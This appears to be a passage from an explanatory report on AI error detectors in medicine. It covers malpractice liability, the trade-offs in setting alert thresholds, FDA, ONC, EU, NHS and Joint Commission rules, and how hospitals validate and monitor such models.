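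In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval of a device bars state-law claims that would impose safety requirements different from federal ones. But most AI imaging software reaches the market through clearance, a lighter review that compares it with an existing device. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), clearance generally doesn't block design-defect claims.

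### Whether fear of lawsuits lowers thresholds

According to Penn State, Baird argues that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because a patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then face unnecessary scans and anxiety. If this is right, liability may also lead hospitals and vendors to set thresholds too low.

Suppose that a missed bleed costs society $1 million and an unnecessary follow-up costs $2,000. Under the cost rule, the best threshold for a follow-up is about a 0.2% chance of a bleed. If the radiologist bears $100,000 of the first cost through higher insurance premiums and lost work, but only $20 of the second, the radiologist has an incentive to use a threshold ten times lower, about 0.02%. Fear of lawsuits is also common. In a survey of breast imaging specialists that *Radiologist burnout* cites, it was the third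 most common source of stress and affected more than half of them.

There is less evidence that radiologists give in to AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 52% of their alerts, even though the system recorded the alerts. A survey about trust can't show whether radiologists give in, because they can distrust a flag and still order a scan to protect themselves. But these results don't suggest that radiologists are afraid to disagree with software.

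Fear of liability could also raise thresholds. A hospital that worries about rejected flags in its records can reduce their number by flagging less, as the strict setting did in the example. Or it can avoid them entirely by not using a detector, but then the patient gets no benefit from the errors it would have caught. The AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, says that concern about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

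None of these studies compares the thresholds hospitals chose before and after a change in liability, so they can't show which effect is larger. The claim is more convincing about what doctors do after a flag than about how hospitals and vendors choose thresholds. Vendors also have a commercial reason to limit false flags, because customers complain about them, as Penda's clinicians did.

### Liability shields and vendor contracts

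In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for harmful errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA bases this policy on physicians' limited control over how others develop and deploy AI.

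This kind of shield is called a safe harbour. It would help most when a doctor follows a wrong AI result that looked reasonable. Its effect is less clear for a radiologist who rejects a correct flag, because a lawmaker could treat the rejection as either careful use of the software or a failure to use it as intended. Protecting only doctors who agreed with the AI would strengthen the incentive that Baird worries about, while protecting every doctor who had the software switched on would reward clicking through alerts.

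A better version of the liability shield would protect a doctor who records an independent reading, looks again after the flag and notes a reason for rejecting it. The hospital would qualify by testing its threshold on local patients, publishing the error rates and checking a sample of unflagged cases. Patients would still need someone to compensate them. If the shield protects the doctor and the contract protects the vendor, patients will be compensated only if the hospital pays.

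State medical boards seem to favour a different approach. Their federation's principles, as the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld described them to Law360, would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Jurors may lean the same way. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Radiologists are divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

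Contracts shift much of the risk before any patient is harmed. An indemnification clause makes one party pay the other's losses, so a vendor can use it to pass the cost of lawsuits to the hospital. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. Such a clause doesn't stop a patient from suing the vendor, but it determines who finally pays. Sampson shows that a contract can also affect what a court considers the vendor's job.

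Some vendors may accept more of the risk. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a standoff between health systems and leading AI developers. He said the healthcare provider remains the liable party in most states, but he also pointed to Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, which has taken out malpractice insurance.

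It would make sense for whoever controls an error detector's threshold to bear the risk of a bad one. If the vendor sets the threshold, it should cover the resulting losses and guarantee a minimum sensitivity on the hospital's equipment. If the hospital changes the threshold, it should take responsibility for the change, provided the vendor has supplied the error rates at other thresholds. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before any software update that shifts the scores, because this changes the effective threshold.

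## What health regulators and hospitals require

Regulators and hospital accreditors can influence a threshold before anyone is harmed, whereas a jury considers it only afterward. None of the health rules described here sets a general minimum sensitivity or maximum false-positive rate for AI error detectors. Some require manufacturers to test their software and disclose the results, and others require hospitals to decide who controls an alert and how to check it.

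| Instrument | What it requires on error rates | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for imaging triage software | Testing and disclosure | In force |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Recommends disclosure for software that wants to stay outside device law | Final since January 2026, not binding |
| US health-IT certification | Disclosure | In force, with a proposal to remove it |
| US non-discrimination rule | A process | In force since May 2025 |
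| EU AI Act | Disclosure and a process | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU medical device regulation | Clinical evidence, with no set rate | In force, with a proposal to revise it |
| UK device law and NHS safety standards | A process | In force, with device reforms planned |
| Joint Commission alarm goal | A process | In force in its present form since January 2026 |
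| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | A process | Voluntary |

### Which detectors count as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets all of four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and radiology reports.
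3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. Applied to the detectors in the earlier cases, they give these results:

| Detector | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction and allergy alerts | Not a device | FDA lists them as exempt if the doctor can review their basis |
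| Sepsis alarm | Device | It detects a life-threatening condition and supports an urgent decision |
| Second reader of X-rays or mammograms | Device | It analyses an image |
| Proofreader that reads only the report | Uncertain | No example in the guidance matches it |

Software that doesn't analyze images can still be a device if its predictions are urgent. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, FDA will oversee it as a device. FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows when a doctor has no time to consider other information.

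FDA enforces its device rules against some software that reads only text, but not all of it. It will not enforce them against a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary. But a program that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should move to a larger hospital is a device. Proofreading software that flags when a report changes a fracture from left to right gives no advice about treatment, so there is probably a good case that the rules don't cover it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not explained how it views the full range of documentation tools.

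AI Consult, the checker in the Nairobi clinics, would be difficult to classify if a company sold it in the United States, because the same product can contain both exempt functions and device functions. A yellow response about missing history looks like exempt support, but a red response about a severely dehydrated toddler looks like an urgent warning, and therefore a device function.

The January revision changed less than FDA's commissioner suggested in presenting it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The agency also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington points out that its overall approach is the same. The revision still doesn't define "time-critical", and it mentions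 AI only in a list of methods that software might use.

The fourth criterion gives developers a reason to disclose how well their software works. FDA recommends that they describe the data behind it, the results of validation studies and any missing patient information. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which facts it used, how the cases were distributed or what drove the recommendation. A developer that disclosed all this could avoid FDA review. However, the guidance doesn't recommend reporting error rates at the threshold a hospital will use, and FDA doesn't check an exempt product's figures before it goes on sale.

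### What a cleared product has to show

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For triage software, which moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list, the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw also requires the manufacturer to test the software by itself and show that it provides effective triage. The labelling must give the algorithm's accuracy with confidence intervals, break the results down by factors such as disease stage and scanner, and describe when the software may fail. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

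Triage software isn't allowed to remove a scan from the reading list or mark a location on the image. A system that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist, like the one simulated with the San Francisco data, would therefore need a different route to market.

In March 2026, the FDA cleared Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise to flag brain CT scans that may show a recent stroke caused by blocked blood flow (FDA, 2026). The company tested it on 977 thin-slice cases and 1,050 thicker-slice cases from five US hospital networks. Specialists decided which scans showed a stroke. The public summary lists five operating thresholds for each slice thickness.

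The next table applies three of the thin-slice settings to 1,000 scans, on the assumption that 50 show a stroke:

| Score threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Strokes flagged | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 89.2% | 84.1% | 45 | 151 | 23% |
| 0.083 | 87.3% | 89.8% | 44 | 97 | 31% |
| 0.101 | 84.5% | 93.1% | 42 | 66 | 39% |

Moving from the strictest setting to the most lenient adds about 36 false flags for each extra stroke flagged. A hospital can calculate this because the company published both rates at every setting, which few vendors of sepsis models or citation checkers do. The hospital also needs to know how common strokes are among its own scans. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that about a third of the test scans showed a stroke, and at that rate 73% of the flags at the most lenient setting would be correct.

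The summary also shows why a threshold needs testing on each kind of scan. A threshold of 0.091 gives almost the same sensitivity on thin and thick slices (86.1% and 85.7%), but the false-positive rate is 8.6% on thin slices and 15.6% on thick ones. A hospital that switched from thin to thick slices and kept the same threshold could get nearly twice as many false positives.

Harrison.ai describes 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the "typical, but not prescriptive" bar for triage devices. One of its ten settings falls below that bar, at 78.1% sensitivity. The older product used for comparison had 63.5% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity for blocked large arteries. Equivalence to an existing product is therefore not a fixed standard of accuracy, though the older product's figures don't prove that the new software is better, because they cover a narrower set of strokes.

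The evidence for faster care is indirect. In a bench test on 277 positive scans, the software took an average of 82 seconds to send a notification. Harrison.ai compared this with published reading times, including a figure of about 59 minutes from another company's application and a different type of scan. The comparison suggests how much time a warning could save, but it doesn't measure whether radiologists opened the scans sooner or how they responded after weeks of false flags.

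### Changing the threshold after clearance

A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Moving the operating threshold changes sensitivity and specificity, so it may well require one. FDA's letter to Harrison.ai refers the company to guidance on deciding whether a change needs a new clearance.

A predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews along with the device, lets a manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The plan also describes how the manufacturer will develop and test the changes, and their possible benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a mammography company to reset the threshold for each new scanner if a test on at least 200 cancers showed that sensitivity had stayed above 85%. Google's researchers in London made a change before reliable cancer results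 existed. A plan that allowed changes that quickly would have to explain how the company would protect sensitivity until those results were available.

Annalise Enterprise has no authorised plan, according to the database entry *K253818 Annalise Enterprise*. But its ten cleared settings provide some of the same flexibility, since Harrison.ai has already submitted evidence for each one. The public summary doesn't specify whether the hospital or the company chooses among them. FDA has also begun to include such plans in its device categories. *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* creates a category for imaging software that comes with one.

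The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, so a hospital that selects a setting described in the labelling is using the product as labelled. If it chooses a setting outside the labelling, the manufacturer's test results no longer support that use. If it alters the software, it risks taking on a manufacturer's duties. A hospital that expects to tune a threshold should ask which settings the clearance covers before buying.

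In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from premarket review under certain conditions, including for companies that already had a clearance for a similar product. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would also cover entirely new products, including ones built on new architectures and data sources. FDA denied the petition in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

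FDA rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in the software by looking at the images. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* explains that, according to the agency, a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The same argument applies to relying on users to notice a bad threshold. FDA also examined several years of clearances for one type of detection software. It had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies with an earlier clearance. This is good evidence that an earlier clearance doesn't make a company's next test sound.

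FDA suggested change control plans. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of generative AI, evaluate it before sale and monitor it afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so developers of note checkers and similar tools may get clearer rules.

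### Model cards and the proposal to remove them

A second set of federal rules covers electronic health records. Developers can have their software certified through a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC). Certified software can qualify for incentives in federal programmes, according to Healthcare Dive. Since the start of 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool as part of certified software have had to disclose a set of facts about it, often called a model card. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items on how the developer built, validated and maintains the tool.

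This rule requires disclosure. It sets no minimum sensitivity for a sepsis model and lets developers choose which performance measures to report. A card can report an AUC without the error rates at the score that triggers a hospital's alerts. Epic's revised model needed very different scores at different health systems to catch the same share of cases, so even one national set of error rates on the card would have been misleading for some of them.

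ONC's latest proposed rule, HTI-5, would now eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ONC argues that the criteria it would cut are already well established in the market, duplicate other rules or impede innovation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for removing the cards.

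The California Attorney General (2026) responded in February with a letter comparing the cards to a nutrition label. HealthLeaders quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the requirement "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level". In August, The Regulatory Review still described HTI-5 as a proposal. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, the certification body Drummond Group advises developers to keep their existing disclosures until the rule is final.

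ONC has a point about clinical utility, because a doctor looking at an alert is unlikely to open a 31-entry card. The people most likely to use a card are those who decide whether to switch the tool on and what score should trigger an alert. A shorter card with sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value at five thresholds would be more useful to them than the current one or none.

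Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This applies to software they buy as well as software they build.

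The rule requires a process but doesn't set an acceptable gap in error rates between groups. When the health department issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. If model cards disappear, hospitals will still have this duty but may know less about the tools they have to examine. Large hospitals can compare false negatives between groups in their own data, but small ones may have to write to the vendor and keep a copy of the reply.

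### The EU AI Act and device law

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. This class includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. Most second readers and sepsis alarms would qualify.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a numerical minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The red window used in Nairobi, which a clinician has to acknowledge but may ignore, would fit this requirement better than one that blocks the order.

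The Act also gives hospitals duties as "deployers". They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify how many false flags those people can reasonably read. A hospital could therefore give a qualified reviewer 1,000 flags a day and comply on paper, even though nobody could oversee the system properly.

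These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026 to uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

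One listed use is AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A checker that a judge's staff use to decide whether a cited opinion supports an argument may qualify. The same checker would not qualify in a law firm, where rules of court would remain the main constraint.

The Act also contains an exception that seems to fit error detectors well. A listed use may be exempt from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk and only improves the result of a completed human activity or performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that confirms whether a case number exists could probably rely on this, but one that flags for a judge that a lawyer has misrepresented a holding would have a weaker claim, because its output could influence the decision. The exception doesn't cover medical devices, so a hospital's second reader stays high-risk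 even though it checks a radiologist's finished work.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to these products. It generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The manufacturer has to justify the product's benefits and risks with clinical evidence and keep collecting data after sale, but the regulation doesn't set a single sensitivity that all products must meet. A substantial change to the threshold could require a new assessment, much as in the United States.

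In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would lower the risk class of some software and stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. If the changes became law, manufacturers would have fewer overlapping files to prepare. Hospitals should then check whether manufacturers must still declare accuracy under the device rules.

### Safety officers in the NHS

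In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under rules from 2002 that it plans to reform. Manufacturers of some diagnostic software can still place it in the lowest risk class and declare for themselves that it complies, without an outside assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and the regulator test how to oversee AI devices, but neither the programme nor these rules set a required error rate.

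NHS England is more specific about who must take responsibility inside a hospital. Its standards DCB0129, for manufacturers, and DCB0160, for organisations that use health software, each require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will control it, and approves a written safety case before the software goes live.

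For an error detector, both kinds of mistake belong in that log. "The software misses a pneumothorax" is an obvious hazard, but so is "staff stop reading the warnings because most are false". The standards don't specify the threshold that balances these hazards, but they require a named clinician to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Published studies of US sepsis alerts mostly lack that explanation.

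In guidance from April 2025, NHS England applied the same approach to software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. It expects hospitals to complete a safety case, and it says products that use generative AI to summarise a visit are likely to be medical devices. The clinician remains responsible for checking the draft.

### The Joint Commission's alarm goal

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most US hospitals, addressed alarm fatigue for years through its National Patient Safety Goals. In January 2026 it replaced these with National Performance Goals. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the change added no new requirements. Some of the goals exceed Medicare's requirements for hospitals, according to McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*.

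The alarm requirement in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) has two parts. A hospital first identifies its most important alarm signals. It has to consider advice from clinical staff, the risk if nobody responds, its own record of incidents, published guidelines, and whether a signal is needed or merely adds to alarm fatigue. It then writes policies that cover:

- clinically appropriate settings
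- when staff may change a setting or disable an alarm
- who has authority to set, change or switch off the alarm's parameters
- how staff monitor and respond to signals
- how the hospital checks that each alarm has accurate settings and works properly.

Of these instruments, this goal comes closest to requiring a hospital to name the person who controls a threshold. It doesn't set a false-alarm rate, so an inspector could find a policy complete even if 95% of the alarms were false. It also refers to "clinical alarm systems" without mentioning AI, drug-order alerts or radiology software. A bedside monitor clearly counts. A sepsis score that pages a nurse looks similar enough that a hospital would be wise to include it, but a proofreading tool that leaves flags in a list probably falls outside the goal.

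Two related requirements partly fill the gap. Hospitals must have written criteria for early warning signs that a patient is deteriorating, along with the action to take. They must also choose one high-risk process at least every 18 months and assess how it could fail. A hospital could use that assessment to test an AI threshold before changing it, although it isn't required to. A separate edition of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) applies the alarm goal to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

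The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, wrote guidance specifically on AI. CHAI (2025) announced it in September 2025 as the first instalment of their joint work. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring, risk and bias assessment, and reporting of safety events, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* adds that hospitals should have policies for validating AI locally, and that the two organisations plan more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

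Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. So a hospital can keep its accreditation without following it. The later playbooks could be more useful if they specify what a local test must report, because "validate the model" can mean anything from calculating an AUC to reading a sample of unflagged cases.

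### How hospital committees approve a detector

Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the better-known approval systems. Its oversight committee for clinical algorithms brings together people from the health system and the medical school, with expertise in patient care, data science and regulation. In 2022 Duke reported that the committee was managing 52 models. Each one passes through four stages:

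1. The team develops the model and tests it on past data.
2. The model runs silently on current patients.
3. Staff use it in a limited setting while the team measures whether it helps.
4. The hospital deploys it generally and continues to monitor it.

The committee reviews the evidence before a model moves to the next stage. The silent stage is the best time to choose a threshold, because the team can count the alerts that each possible threshold would produce on its own wards. The team can then use the limited trial to learn whether staff respond to the alerts, which staff don't see during the silent stage.

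Reviewers at Stanford Health Care put more weight on whether a tool is worth using. They assess whether a model is fair, useful and reliable. They interview the people it would affect, simulate its benefits under realistic limits on staff, and estimate what it would cost to maintain. Stanford described six such assessments in 2024, after which two tools had moved on to planning and implementation. Modelling staff limits can show that a threshold is too low, as in the NewYork-Presbyterian simulation.

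Both systems set a threshold for each tool rather than a standard alert rate for all tools. This is sensible because a rate that suits mammogram alerts would overwhelm a sepsis team, but it means each approval should record who accepted the threshold and what would reopen the decision.

For a sepsis alert, the head of the emergency department and the chief nursing officer could approve the threshold together, because the first is responsible for missed cases and the second for most of the people who receive the alerts. A data scientist would supply the error rates but wouldn't decide how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one missed case. If the chosen threshold normally produces 140 alerts a week, chance alone would rarely push the count above about 175. The policy could require a review when the weekly count rises above about 175 or falls below about 105, since a sudden fall may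 mean that the software has stopped receiving data.

These limits assume that alerts occur independently. Real alerts come in clusters, so a hospital should base its limits on how much its own alert counts have varied in past weeks. It should also track alerts per patient, because the total can understate a change, as it did for Epic's original sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived.

Because an alert count doesn't include missed cases, the committee would need a second trigger based on patients who developed sepsis without a warning. It would also need a third based on how often staff act on correct alerts. If that rate falls from 60% to 40%, the threshold may need to change even though the software performs as it did when it was approved.

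### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2023 national survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from their electronic health record supplier. Paige Nong and colleagues, who published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2025, found that 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them on local data for accuracy, but only 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

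The federal government's analysis of the 2024 survey reported higher figures, with 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the difference may reflect real improvement, but hospitals were describing their own work, and a hospital could answer "yes" after evaluating one model out of ten. Neither figure shows whether a hospital calculated error rates at its operating threshold, or changed anything as a result.

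### Whether small hospitals can do this work

Critics of lighter federal rules argue that someone still has to do the work that vendors are no longer required to do. The Regulatory Review describes HTI-5 as weakening oversight of AI in health care. If developers disclose less, each hospital has to find out more for itself, and the survey suggests that hospitals with the least money are the least likely to do so.

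The difficulty is partly statistical, so it would remain even if a small hospital hired a data scientist. A critical access hospital has at most 25 inpatient beds. If it has 60 sepsis cases a year and its model detects 36 of them, measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 71%. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 370 cases, or six years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

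The false flags are easier to measure. If 20% of the model's flags were correct, those 36 cases would come with 144 false flags. After one year, the hospital would have 180 flags to review, enough to estimate the positive predictive value at between about 14% and 26%. A small hospital can therefore find out whether its alerts waste time, but it has to rely on someone else to learn how many patients they miss. As with clinicians' complaints in Nairobi, this could lead the hospital to set its threshold too high.

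Deregulation wouldn't give the rural hospital another source for the number it can't measure, but its supporters can fairly criticise the current model cards. A vendor's national figure doesn't show how a model performs on one rural ward, and detailed paperwork may favour large developers that can afford to produce it. ONC also expects the proposed cuts to reduce costs for both providers and developers.

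Some proposals would help large institutions more than small ones. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that such systems should be regulated, but not like commercial devices. Duke or Stanford could probably meet the framework's conditions, but a hospital that buys its only sepsis model from its records vendor would not benefit directly.

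Pooling data would address the shortage of cases. Ten hospitals with 60 sepsis cases a year each would together have 600, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about four percentage points. The vendor is best placed to organise this because it already runs the same software in all of them. The American College of Radiology has started a registry that collects imaging AI results from many sites. The hospitals in a pool would have to use the same definition of sepsis and report results separately for each threshold. A combined figure could still hide one hospital where the model works badly, so each would also need to review its own missed cases, a manageable 24 a year.
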